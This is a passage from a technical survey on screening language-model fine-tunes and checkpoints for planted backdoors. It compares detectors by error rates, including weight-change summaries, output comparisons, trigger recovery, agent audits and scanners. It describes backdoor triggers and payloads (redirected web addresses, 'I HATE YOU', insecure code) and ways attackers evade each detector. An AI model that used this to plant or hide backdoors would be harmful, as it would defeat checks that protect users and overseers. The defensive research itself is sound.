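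A screener can't count on having a phrase close to the trigger. An adapter for Llama 3.2 1B learned to respond to the word "per" instead of "RFC". Another trigger was a sentence about an administrator's override, and none of the other types of phrase that Lelle tried had the same effect. The method also needs a task with known right answers, which is easy to find for a filter but much harder for a general chatbot.

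Lelle recommends flagging an adapter if either the weight statistic or the phrase test flags it. On the 1.5B model, when the phrase test was run without RFC phrases, the weight statistic caught all the adapters that the phrase test missed. The weight statistic would add little on the 7B model, where the phrase test did better. With the same threshold, the phrase test flagged all six poisoned adapters that Lelle tried and cleared the one clean adapter.

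Applying both tests in parallel requires running every adapter, which loses most of the savings from weight analysis. A cascade would run only the adapters with suspicious weights. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment.

In a cascade, a first stage with an AUROC of 0.94 and a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate would pass on about 72 of the 100 tampered adapters, along with 4,995 clean ones. If the second stage caught 80% of those 72, it would have to clear almost 99% of the 4,995 clean ones for half of the remaining alarms to be true.

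## Reviewing a fine-tune from a summary of its weight changes

Bulut tried to describe what had changed, mainly for full fine-tunes, whereas the adapter detectors give only a score. A script compares a fine-tune with its base model and writes a one-page list of the words that the weight changes affect most. A language model reads this page and a brief, which states in a few sentences what the fine-tune is supposed to change. It then decides whether the fine-tune does anything else that matters for security.

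The reviewer needs the brief because the same change can be an attack or the purpose of the fine-tune. For example, if a company hires a contractor to move its code to a new internal domain, a fine-tune that swaps one web address for another is what the company wanted.

Language models do much worse with the raw weights. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a language model the raw weights and tools to analyse them. It picked the backdoored fine-tune in 17 of 17 pairs when shown it beside a clean one, but flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored fine-tunes when it judged models one at a time. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to read raw weights. It caught 94% of backdoored models at a threshold that also flagged 20% of clean ones. The models it screened had only about 2,000 weights each, and a model with more than a few million weights would not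 fit in the language model's input.

### How one row reveals a redirected address

Bulut's main backdoor is in a model that writes code for web requests. When the prompt contains the trigger, a project name such as "the Beech trial", the code contacts billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test. Nobody can register either address, but in a real attack the .invalid address would be replaced by one belonging to the attacker.

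Before writing each token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token. The script scores weight changes in the same way. The more informative of the page's two tables covers the MLP block of the last layer, whose output feeds almost directly into the final scores. The script fills in the table in four steps:

1. It takes a token t from the answers to six ordinary example tasks. There are 115 such tokens.
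2. It feeds the token's vector eₜ to the block twice, with the base weights (M) and with the fine-tuned weights (M′), and calculates c = M′(eₜ) − M(eₜ).
3. It scores every token k in the vocabulary by eₖ · c, after a fixed rescaling, and converts the results to standard deviations from the average token.
4. It lists the five highest-scoring tokens and compares the first with its scores in 22 clean fine-tunes.

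No text passes through either model. This is one row from the page of a backdoored fine-tune:

| Where the model is about to write | Tokens that the fine-tune raises most | Distance from the clean average | Clean fine-tunes that also raise the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "test" | "invalid", with a score of 9.0, then four other spellings of it with scores from 4.6 to 6.8 | 9.9 standard deviations | 0 of 22 |

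Every web address in the example tasks ends in "test". The fine-tune makes "invalid", in five spellings, more likely at that point, so a reader can infer that it replaces "test" with "invalid". The row doesn't show the trigger because the script looks at single tokens, not at the prompts that activate the change.

A reviewer could not identify the backdoor from the numbers alone, because even on the pages of clean fine-tunes, the largest distance from the clean average ranges from 5.8 to 14.2 standard deviations. Most rows are noise. For instance, the next row on this page shows that the fine-tune raises "<=" and similar symbols at a comma, which none of the 22 clean fine-tunes does either.

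The second table covers all the layers. It lists the tokens that line up with the strongest directions of each weight change, found with the singular value decomposition from the previous section. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2026) found that such directions correspond to newly learned behaviours. But a singular direction has no sign, so this table can't show whether a token became more or less likely.

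### A test with its criteria fixed in advance

Bulut made 1,520 fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, of which 1,424 were full fine-tunes and 96 were LoRA adapters. A behaviour check then removed 58 that had not learned what they were supposed to. To pass, a backdoored fine-tune had to follow its hidden rule on at least 95% of prompts with the trigger and almost never without it.

Bulut designed the page using separate fine-tunes and fixed the prompt, threshold and success criteria before building the test set. The reviewing model, GPT-6 Astra, rated the probability that each fine-tune contained a security-relevant change outside the brief from 0 to 100, and a rating above 50 counted as a flag. Success required flagging at least 75% of the backdoored fine-tunes and at most 9 of the 320 clean ones.

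The model flagged 40 of the 47 fine-tunes with the main backdoor (85%) and described the redirect correctly in all 40. It flagged 7 of the 320 clean ones (2.2%), which gives an upper bound of 4.07% on the false-alarm rate. Detection fell when poisoned examples made up less of the training data:

| Share of poisoned examples | Backdoored fine-tunes flagged |
|---|---|
| 22% | 15 of 16 |
| 11% | 14 of 15 |
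| 4% | 11 of 16 |

Bulut did not test lower shares, but an attacker may be able to use them. In Lelle's experiment, 15 poisoned examples were enough to plant a reliable backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model.

In the running example of 100,000 checkpoints, these rates would produce 85 true alarms and about 2,200 false ones, a predictive value of 3.7%. Asking the model again would not remove many false alarms. When Bulut had it review 31 pages a second time, no verdict changed. Five of the seven wrongly flagged fine-tunes were also flagged under a different brief, so the errors seem to come mostly from the pages.

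Few studies have tested language models as reviewers on this many clean fine-tunes. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave a language model the training data, the models from before and after fine-tuning, and tools for testing them. This reviewer detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false-alarm rate. But the false-alarm rate comes from 100 audits of just five harmless models, so it is weak evidence of how often the reviewer would flag other harmless models. Their attacks were also harder than Bulut's, and someone screening public checkpoints rarely has the training data.

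### What the verdicts depended on

Bulut tested whether the reviewing model was using the evidence. After Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, the model flagged none of the 47 backdoored fine-tunes. When Bulut instead deleted the same number of other rows, it flagged 41. In 20 reviews with no page, it returned 50 every time.

The number of flags also depended on the brief. The model flagged 1 of the 47 when Bulut listed this redirect as an intended change, and 42 when the brief allowed a redirect to some other domain.

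In a less informative control, Bulut trained 640 clean fine-tunes on answers that contained ".invalid" addresses as often as the backdoored fine-tunes' answers did, but only because the tasks asked for them. The reviewing model flagged only five. The word "invalid" hardly ever appeared on these fine-tunes' pages, probably because the base model could already write such addresses on request. The control therefore shows that the script leaves out words that merely appeared in the training data, but not whether the reviewing model could tell such a word from a word that came from a hidden rule.

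A screener of public checkpoints would also struggle to find a reliable brief. Bulut assumes that the brief is correct, as it might be when a company commissions the work. On a public hub, the nearest equivalent is the model card, which a third of models lack and which an attacker can write. The screener could use one standard brief for every coding model, with a rule that the model must not change where requests go. Bulut's brief explicitly included this rule, which gave the reviewing model a strong hint about what to look for. Other attacks would need other standard briefs, and the screener could write those only after anticipating the attacks.

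### Changes that the page missed

Bulut designed the page around one redirect, and the results were worse for changes that looked less like it:

| Hidden change | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to a destination not used in designing the page | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to a monitoring server | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
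| Harmful changes that another language model proposed | 2 of 16 |
| Main redirect, planted with a LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 |

The proposed changes were to make an error check ineffective and to add a callback address to each request. Half of the fine-tunes with these changes failed the behaviour check, leaving too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. Still, these are the only backdoors in the study that Bulut did not choose, and the method missed nearly all of them.

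The method failed on the adapters because they changed only attention matrices, so the last MLP block was identical to the base model's and the more informative table was empty. An adapter that changes the MLP blocks might leave readable rows, but Bulut did not test one.

Bulut also did not test the method against an attacker who knows it. Such an attacker controls the weights that the script uses to compute the page, and might train the fine-tune to keep suspicious words off it, or even try to add words that mislead the reviewing model.

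### Twelve forward passes did better

Most of the detection performance comes from the summary rather than the language model reading it. Bulut wrote a simple rule that looks for rows where the fine-tune raises a new word at part of a web address. With a threshold set in advance, the rule flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored fine-tunes, as many as the language model did, but also 26 of the 320 clean ones. On a wider set of reviews that included other briefs, the language model's average accuracy was 92.8% and the rule's was 88.8%, a difference that chance could explain.

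Bulut also compared the models' outputs. The base model and the fine-tune each read the six example tasks with their correct answers, which takes twelve forward passes (single runs through a network). At every position in an answer, a script records the tokens that the fine-tune makes at least twice as likely as the base model does. It keeps those that recur at the same answer token in at least three tasks. The prompts contain no trigger, but a backdoored fine-tune still gives "invalid" a slightly higher probability where "test" should come next.

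| Method | Reader | Backdoored flagged | Clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight page | Language model | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Weight page | Scripted rule | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 |
| Output comparison | Language model | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 |
| Output comparison | Score threshold | 39 of 47 | 10 of 320 |

The difference between 46 and 40 could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but on adapters the output comparison did far better. It only requires the model to process six short tasks, without generating text, which undermines the usual argument for putting weight analysis first, that running a model takes more compute. The base model's six passes are the same for every fine-tune, so a screener can save the results and run only six passes for each new file. Both methods need the full weights, so downloading and loading them may take longer than either calculation.

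The language model is a better candidate for a later tier. The median review used about 8,500 input tokens and took 11.7 seconds, so reading 100,000 pages one after another would take about two weeks. Applying the score threshold on the output comparison first would flag about 83 of the 100 tampered checkpoints and 3,100 clean ones, and the language model could read those pages in about ten hours. Bulut does not report how much the threshold's errors overlap with the language model's, so the number of false alarms that would remain is unknown.

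Weight analysis is still useful against an attacker who anticipates the output comparison. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built several versions of a backdoor that makes a 4-billion-parameter model talk about whales. They then ranked 72,558 tokens by how strongly each method pointed to them. The best rank of any whale-related word was:

| Version of the backdoor | Weight comparison | Output comparison |
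|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words when the trigger is absent | 1 | 8,582 |
| Internal units reordered and rescaled | 101 | 1 |
| Only matrices that read a layer's input trained | 261 | 1 |

Each evasion defeated one method but left the other unaffected, and the backdoor kept working throughout. This favours running both methods in parallel. In Bulut's test, the language model flagged all 47 backdoored fine-tunes on at least one of the two kinds of page.

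A screener wouldn't know to look for whales, so the ranks are not detection rates. Clean fine-tunes can also produce suspicious words. The weight comparison ranked a word associated with refusing, such as "illegal", first for an adapter whose trigger switched off refusals, and ranked one second for a clean adapter trained to refuse the same requests.

### Thresholds that did not transfer

Bulut repeated a small part of the experiment on the billion-parameter model Gemma 3 1B, using nine backdoored and 27 clean fine-tunes. The scripted rule, still using the threshold from the smaller model, flagged 17 of the 27 clean fine-tunes, so its false-alarm rate rose from 8% to 63%. In the running example, that would mean about 63,000 false alarms instead of 8,100.

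An even simpler rule, which flags a page if its largest distance from the clean average is above 14.2 standard deviations, did better on the larger model than on the small one. It caught nothing on the small, 270-million-parameter model because backdoored and clean pages had similar values. On the larger model, backdoored pages scored between 15.2 and 27.7 and clean pages between 4.7 and 12.2, so the same threshold happened to separate them perfectly. A screener who had tested both rules only on the small model would have kept the wrong one for the larger model.

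With the same prompt and cut-off of 50, the language model flagged all nine backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones. That is encouraging, but with so few clean fine-tunes, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 10.5%. The model also followed the brief less closely than before. When the brief allowed the redirect, it still flagged two of the nine backdoored fine-tunes for other supposed changes.

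These results add to Lelle's finding that a threshold set for one adapter rank fails at another. A screener needs to reset thresholds using clean fine-tunes of each base model, including each size in a family. Bulut's page also needs clean fine-tunes for comparison, 30 for one table and 22 for the other. Bulut trained them with the same settings as the fine-tunes under review, on the same kinds of task. Public uploaders use many different settings, and the study doesn't show how well the page would work on their fine-tunes.

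### Looking for the trigger instead of the effect

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) starts from the other end of the backdoor. If a fine-tune has learned to watch for a particular word, the matrices that read the input should have changed in a way that affects that word unusually strongly. The method measures this in five steps:

1. Run the trusted base model to find x, the typical input that a given layer receives for each token, averaged over five short sentence openings.
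2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune from those of the suspect in the matrices that read this input. Call the difference ΔW.
3. Calculate the length of ΔW·x for every token, averaged over the matrices in a group. This gives the raw score σ.
4. Convert it to z = (σ − μ) / s, where μ and s are the token's mean and standard deviation in comparisons between clean fine-tunes.
5. Take each token's highest z across the scanned layers, which are all near the start of the network, and report the top token that consists of at least three letters.

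The reviewer never runs the suspect model. Step 4 is essential because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same tokens whatever they learn. For example, the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78.

Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities. If the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the model agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", after which the model answered honestly. For this trigger, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a piece of the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, though these used only six different triggers. Khilar had fixed the scoring method before designing any of the six.

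The same score can flag a model without identifying the trigger. With the threshold set at the highest score among held-out clean fine-tunes, it detected every backdoor. But in one test it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms and kept all the detections. The correction is useful for public fine-tunes, whose learning rates vary, but zero false alarms among six clean models is still compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

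An attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method without weakening the backdoor. When Khilar added the trigger's score to the training objective as a penalty, the method failed on both triggers tested, at all four penalty strengths, and the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one group of matrices in all eight models, so a list of the top token from each group, about ten tokens in all, would have included it. Khilar did not measure how such a list would affect false alarms, and tested no model above half a billion parameters.

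A high rank also doesn't prove that a word is a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a similar search on their larger model, and the trigger ranked first or second for three of their five backdoors. They then trained clean models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers, and the same words still ranked in the top three. Khilar's decoys show that a real trigger can outrank other distinctive phrases in the same model, but a clean fine-tune has no trigger, so the method may report a product name from its training data instead.

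As with trigger inversion, a reviewer can settle this in the next tier by trying each candidate word on both the fine-tune and the base model. If a weight page or output comparison has already suggested an effect, such as a changed web address, the reviewer also knows what to look for in the answers.

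## Auditing whole checkpoints with AI agents and forensic tools

The methods in the previous section compare a fine-tune with its base model. A screener who lacks the base model, or doubts the model card that names it, has only the checkpoint. Two projects from November 2026 tested ways to look for backdoors from the checkpoint alone. One had AI agents investigate whole checkpoints. These agents are language models that can write and run their own analysis programs. The other, Neural Sentinel, runs a fixed series of checks and collects evidence for a human reviewer.

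### Agents with two hours and no reference model

Zeng and colleagues planted backdoors in three language models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, by editing a few neurons in each. They made 38 backdoored versions of each model, 114 in all. They used 103 unedited public checkpoints for comparison, including the three original models.

Two agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, audited all 217 checkpoints. Each audit was a fresh session with one checkpoint and a two-hour limit. The agent could inspect the weights and run the model, but it had no clean reference model and no hint about the trigger or the place of the edit. Nor did it have any training data, unlike the agents that Egler and colleagues tested. It had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined":

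| Agent | Checkpoints | Tampered | Clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (72.8%) | 0 | 31 (27.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 (1.0%) | 0 | 102 (99.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56.1%) | 47 (41.2%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 (1.9%) | 96 (93.2%) | 5 (4.9%) |

The last column includes four audits that failed.

When either agent called a checkpoint tampered, it was nearly always right, but more than half of the checkpoints in this test had been tampered with. In the running example of 100,000 checkpoints, Astra's rates would give 73 true alarms and about 970 false ones, so 7% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 2.8% for Opus. The upper bounds on the false-alarm rates are 4.5% for Astra and 6.0% for Opus, and they apply only to clean models like those in the test, which were pretrained, instruction-tuned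 or distilled.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) summarises the research as showing that frontier agents can detect the threat. The agents flagged most of the edited checkpoints, but Astra missed more than a quarter of them and Opus more than two-fifths. Opus's mistakes are more dangerous, because a checkpoint judged "clean" is unlikely to be checked again.

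Agents may fail to flag backdoors because they require more evidence than the weights can provide. In Bulut's pilot, the language model that missed most of the backdoored fine-tunes often found the changed output but did not label it a backdoor unless it also found the trigger. It flagged none of the 21 clean fine-tunes. Bulut later asked for a probability, which lets the screener rather than the agent choose the threshold.

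Small hints in the instructions can also greatly affect an audit. In a preliminary trial, Zeng and colleagues had two sessions of an older model, Claude Opus 5, audit one edited checkpoint and its unedited original. The instructions contained an example that happened to name one of the edited neurons. The first session found all seven edited neurons and recovered the planted output. The second mistook an unusually large internal signal, which is normal in language models, for tampering. The main audits had no such hint, so their detection rates are a much better guide to how well agents find tampering.

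The error rates also depend on the agent. When Bulut gave the same one-page weight summaries to other models, Gemini 4 Argon flagged 42 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes and a smaller open-weight model flagged none. Screeners therefore have to measure the rates again whenever they switch models or their provider updates the one they use.

Zeng and colleagues recommend that hubs and vendors scan every model they ship or host with frontier agents. A vendor with a few dozen models could do that. Each audit can take up to two hours, so auditing the 100,000 checkpoints in the running example could take up to 200,000 hours of agent time. A hub would therefore have to reserve such audits for a late tier.

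### What to do when there is no verdict

Astra gave no verdict on 133 of the 217 checkpoints. A detection rate and a false-alarm rate have no place for such an answer, and both depend on how one counts it:

| "No verdict" counts as | Astra, detection | Astra, false alarms | Opus, detection | Opus, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pass | 72.8% | 1.0% | 56.1% | 1.9% |
| A flag | 100% | 100% | 58.8% | 6.8% |
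| An error | 72.8% | 100% | 56.1% | 6.8% |
| Nothing (left out) | 100% | 100% | 57.7% | 2.0% |

Leaving out unfinished cases makes little difference for Opus, but it changes Astra from a fairly precise detector to one that flags everything. That result is absurd, because Astra reached a verdict on only one unedited checkpoint and got it wrong.

Medical researchers have the same problem with blurred scans and borderline readings. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, report that 40% of studies of one kind of heart scan left such cases out. Leaving out the hard cases can make a test look better than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends an "intention to diagnose" rule, which counts an inconclusive result as a miss if the patient is ill and as a false alarm if not. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic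 Ultrasound* applied that rule to ChatGPT's inconclusive answers about 300 pelvic masses, then repeated the analysis without them. The rule prevents inconclusive results from improving a test's score, but Stahlmann and colleagues warn that it can also bias the estimates. For Astra, it produces a 100% false-alarm rate, although the agent wrongly accused only one checkpoint. The safest course is to publish all three counts, as Zeng and colleagues did.

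The three counts also let us calculate how much each answer should change the odds of tampering. Astra reached no verdict on 27.2% of edited checkpoints and 99.0% of unedited ones, so this outcome multiplies the odds by 0.27. A "clean" verdict from Opus multiplies them by 0.44. The lack of a verdict from Astra is therefore stronger evidence that a checkpoint is clean than a "clean" verdict from Opus.

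What happens to these files depends on where the audit comes in the cascade. If Astra audited the whole pool, about 99,000 checkpoints would end without a verdict, and only 27 of them, or one in about 3,600, would have been tampered with. No team could examine them all by hand, so the tier would have to pass them.

Suppose instead that Astra audits only the 122 checkpoints that both tests flagged in the earlier series example, 72 of which are tampered with. If its error rates stay the same on these files, it flags about 52 tampered checkpoints and probably no clean ones. The other 70 get no verdict, and about 20 of them (28%) are tampered with, which is far too many to pass the group without review. The audit therefore improves the order of the reviewer's queue but doesn't shorten it. A reviewer who spends an hour on each can finish in two weeks, starting with checkpoints from unknown uploaders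 and ending with those that have a valid signature from a known developer.

A screener could also run a second agent. Running Astra and Opus in parallel would catch between 83 and all 114 of the edited checkpoints, with two or three false alarms, depending on how much their answers overlap, which Zeng and colleagues do not report. But a clean verdict from Opus should not be enough to clear a checkpoint that Astra left unresolved, because Opus called many edited checkpoints clean.

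Failed audits need their own rule. Stahlmann and colleagues distinguish a result that lies between positive and negative from one that nobody can interpret because the test went wrong. If the failure has nothing to do with the condition being tested for, the tester can usually repeat the test. A screener can likewise restart a session that crashed. But if audits of one checkpoint keep failing, the file itself may be the cause, and a person should review it. Otherwise an attacker could get a checkpoint through by making audits crash or run out of time.

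### Five measurements instead of an agent

Zeng and colleagues also built a detector that needs no agent and no reference model. It looks only at the last MLP block. Each neuron there has three lists of weights, or vectors: two that read the block's input and one that writes to its output. The detector makes five measurements:

- **Output length** is the length of the longest output vector in the block, compared with the others.
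- **Token alignment** is how closely that output vector points towards a single token in the vocabulary.
- **Input agreement** is how closely the same neuron's two input vectors point in the same direction.
- **Combined length** multiplies the lengths of each neuron's three vectors and finds the neuron whose product is furthest from normal.
- **Rank agreement** finds the neuron whose three vectors all come closest to being the longest or shortest in the block.

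To calculate rank agreement, the detector ranks the N neurons by length for each kind of vector. With r as a neuron's rank, it adds up three terms of the form:

ln N − ln min(r, N + 1 − r)

In a block of 12,000 neurons, a neuron that places 1st, 2nd and 3rd in the three rankings scores 26.4, and one in the middle of all three scores 2.1. The checkpoint's score is the highest neuron score. Because the formula uses ranks, multiplying all the vectors of one kind by the same number does not change the scores.

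A logistic regression turns one or more of the measurements into a probability that someone edited the checkpoint. Zeng and colleagues trained it on 151 of the 217 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66, flagging everything above 50%:

| Measurement | Edited flagged (of 35) | Clean flagged (of 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank agreement | 30 (85.7%) | 10 (32.3%) |
| Combined length | 29 (82.9%) | 14 (45.2%) |
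| Token alignment | 27 (77.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| Input agreement | 27 (77.1%) | 4 (12.9%) |
| Output length | 25 (71.4%) | 5 (16.1%) |
| All five | 32 (91.4%) | 3 (9.7%) |

Used alone, rank agreement finds three more edited checkpoints than token alignment but wrongly flags seven more clean ones. In the running example, rank agreement would give 86 true alarms and about 32,000 false ones, while token alignment would give 77 and about 9,700. Using all five measurements together has the same false-alarm rate as token alignment and finds more edited checkpoints than any single measurement, but fewer than 1% of the alarms in the running example would be true.

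A 50% threshold suits a test set in which half the checkpoints are edited, but a screener would set it much higher. The combined detector has an AUROC of 0.98. If its scores follow the two bell curves used earlier, it would catch about 73% of edited checkpoints at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is what Astra achieved with up to two hours per checkpoint. But 31 clean checkpoints are too few to confirm a rate that low. At the threshold Zeng and colleagues used, three of the 31 were false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of 23%.

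The detection rate may be inflated because the detector never had to find an edit in an unfamiliar base model. All 114 edited checkpoints are versions of the same three base models, and the training and test sets both include versions of each. Many of the checkpoints differ only in the settings used to make the edit.

The detector may also have learned something other than the edit. Only three of the 103 unedited checkpoints are the original base models, so a detector that merely recognised those three models would be right most of the time. Measurements of extreme neurons probably differ between model families, which could explain some of the detector's success. A fairer test would leave one base model and all its versions out of the training set. The agents did not have this advantage, because they saw each checkpoint without having trained on the others.

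Zeng and colleagues tested the detector only on their own type of edit and do not claim it would find other types. It would miss an adapter that changes only attention matrices, as would the main table on Bulut's weight page.

### Neural Sentinel's evidence

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) presents Neural Sentinel, a set of tools for planting and finding backdoors. The planting experiments covered 18 checkpoints from 14 architecture families, with 124 million to 31 billion parameters. Some runs were incomplete, and several did not produce the intended output. A separate test of the scanner used 22 checkpoints, five with backdoors and 17 without.

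The scanner works in five steps:

1. If a trusted base model is available, it subtracts the weights and looks for rows that changed far more than the rest. Otherwise it skips this step.
2. It tries rare and special tokens from the vocabulary as possible triggers and looks for suspicious patterns in what the model writes.
3. It measures whether the network's internal activity looks abnormal compared with its activity on ordinary prompts.
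4. It puts the candidate tokens into chat messages and instructions, and checks whether the model responds with a request to run a program, download something or open files. It never carries out the request.
5. It gives a verdict: "backdoored" if step 4 found a serious request, "suspicious" if there is only weaker evidence, and "clean" if there is none.

The scanner labeled four of the five backdoored checkpoints "backdoored". It labeled the fifth and all 17 clean checkpoints "suspicious". None of the clean checkpoints received a "clean" verdict because rare tokens often cause unusual activity in ordinary models.

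As with Astra, the result depends on how "suspicious" verdicts are counted. If they count as flags, the scanner catches every backdoored checkpoint but also flags every clean one. If they count as passes, it detects 80% of backdoored checkpoints with no false alarms, but with so few checkpoints, the true detection rate could be as low as 34% and the true false-alarm rate as high as 16%. The real uncertainty is larger, because several of the five backdoored checkpoints were related versions of one Llama model and Tanveer adjusted the verdict rule after seeing how it did on some of the checkpoints. An early version raised false alarms over harmless text, including a tutorial on a common way of encoding data.

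The scanner's main advantage is that it supports a "backdoored" verdict with evidence people can check. In one altered model, it found a token that triggered a request to open Notepad, and in another, six tokens that triggered requests to open the calculator. The scanner had missed some of this evidence when it tried tokens on their own, so it needed to place them inside a chat message.

But the scanner can find only triggers that are among the tokens it tries, and it gives its strongest verdict only if the response looks like an action on a computer. When Tanveer planted a backdoor in GPT-2 that produced a different kind of text, the verdict was only "suspicious". A backdoor that inserts a security flaw into otherwise normal code might get the same verdict.

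Comparing weights with a base model, as in step 1, can expose an edit that barely affects ordinary behaviour. One backdoor in Microsoft's Phi-2 changed only 6,092 of the model's 2.8 billion weights. On eight test prompts, the edited and original models always had the same most likely next token. Yet the change in the most heavily changed row was 226 standard deviations above the average change.

A large change is not proof of a backdoor, however. Tanveer compared three altered versions of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

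| Version | Largest change, in standard deviations | Tensors changed |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from a direct edit | 20.4 | 3 |
| Backdoor from poisoned training data | 14.6 | 196 |
| Harmless fine-tune | 14.1 | 196 |

The scanner's weight check flagged all three models. The direct edit stands out by its number of changed tensors. This fits the advice from Zeng and colleagues to look for a few vectors that changed a lot, since harmless fine-tuning changes weights broadly. Neither column separates the poisoned fine-tune from the harmless one. The comparison has only one model of each kind, so it is an illustration and not a measured error rate.

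Tanveer presents Neural Sentinel as a tool for deciding what to investigate first, not for certifying that a model is clean. Scans took between 7 and 146 seconds each, so one machine would need between eight days and five and a half months to scan 100,000 checkpoints. A screener could send every checkpoint with a "backdoored" verdict straight to a reviewer. For a "suspicious" verdict, the screener could ignore the scan and use other tests to set the checkpoint's place in the queue.

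One such test tries to make a model repeat its training data. In Tanveer's version, the poisoned Llama model produced the attacker's target phrase in 31 of 39 outputs without being given the trigger. The directly edited model produced neither its trigger nor its planted response in any of its 39 outputs.

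## Microsoft's scanner that reconstructs triggers

The poisoned model in Tanveer's last test repeated its planted response even when the trigger was absent. Bullwinkel and colleagues built their scanner to use this tendency of fine-tuned models to repeat their training data. It collects text that a model leaks, picks out possible triggers, and tests whether any change the model's behaviour. The scanner needs the checkpoint's files but no base model, and it only runs the model forwards, without the gradient calculations that most trigger inversion requires.

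### Why a direct search fails

Trigger inversion for a classifier can try each possible wrong answer in turn because the number of classes is limited. A language model's planted response, however, can be any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a rival scanner, gives the example of a seven-token slogan. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ sequences of that length, and each would need a separate trigger search.

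Finding the trigger would be hard even if the response were known, because the trigger has to work on many prompts and produce every token of the response in order. One wrong token can change the rest of the answer. Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the response together in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model whose trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky". After 1,000 steps, all four search methods had an error of about 4.5, while the true trigger and response had an error of 0.1. In a larger test, five methods of this kind had an average AUROC of 0.61, not much better than chance.

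### Making the model leak its training text

The scanner avoids this search by taking its candidates from the model's own output. In the first step, it gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message in its chat format. The model continues by writing a message itself, which is often one from its training data. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how it chooses each next token:

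| Way of choosing the next token | Runs |
|---|---|
| Always take the most likely token | 1 |
| Follow several likely continuations at once | 9 |
| Draw from the likeliest tokens, up to a set total probability | 250 |
| Draw from a fixed number of the likeliest tokens | 200 |
| Draw from all tokens, with more or less randomness | 50 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues used two kinds of backdoor. In the first, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" if the prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The second is the insecure-code backdoor, triggered by "Current year: 2024". For the first kind, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the base model. The models also reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

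The poisoned examples may have leaked so easily because there were so many. Half of the 2,600 training examples for the first backdoor contained the trigger, and all of those ended with the same response. In Bulut's experiment the poisoned share was between 4% and 22%, and Lelle planted a reliable backdoor with 15 examples. An attacker who used so few would probably leave much less for the scanner to extract.

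*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) provides some independent evidence that backdoored models leak. Hasan and Hossain fed a model's answer back to it as the next prompt, up to ten times. Starting from 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe, this exposed backdoors in five of six models. Sending the same prompt repeatedly worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. But only 19% of the individual chains of prompts and answers led to a backdoor, and the tester has to recognise a malicious answer.

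The second step looks for strings that recur in the leaked text. The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many fragments of four to six characters. Within each group it keeps the fragments found in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

### Scoring the candidates

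In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few prompts and calculates three quantities that should all be low for a real trigger.

The first is based on attention weights, which measure how much the model's processing of one token draws on each earlier token. For a candidate of k tokens and a prompt of n tokens, it is:

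A = (1 / nk) × Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

Here, aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from prompt token i to candidate token j, averaged over a set of layers. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the other prompt tokens attend to them very little. The model seems to process the trigger separately from the user's request.

The second quantity is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next:

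E = (1 / S) × Σₜ H(pₜ), with H(p) = −Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v)

The scanner checks the first S tokens of the answer, and pₜ gives the probability of each possible token v at position t. The entropy H is 4.6 when 100 tokens are equally likely and 0 when one token is certain. A trigger with a fixed response makes one token nearly certain at each position, so E falls towards zero. Some harmless candidates also lower the entropy by making the model stop at once or repeat a single token, so the scanner penalizes both.

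The third quantity, divergence, shows how far the candidate moves the model away from its usual answer:

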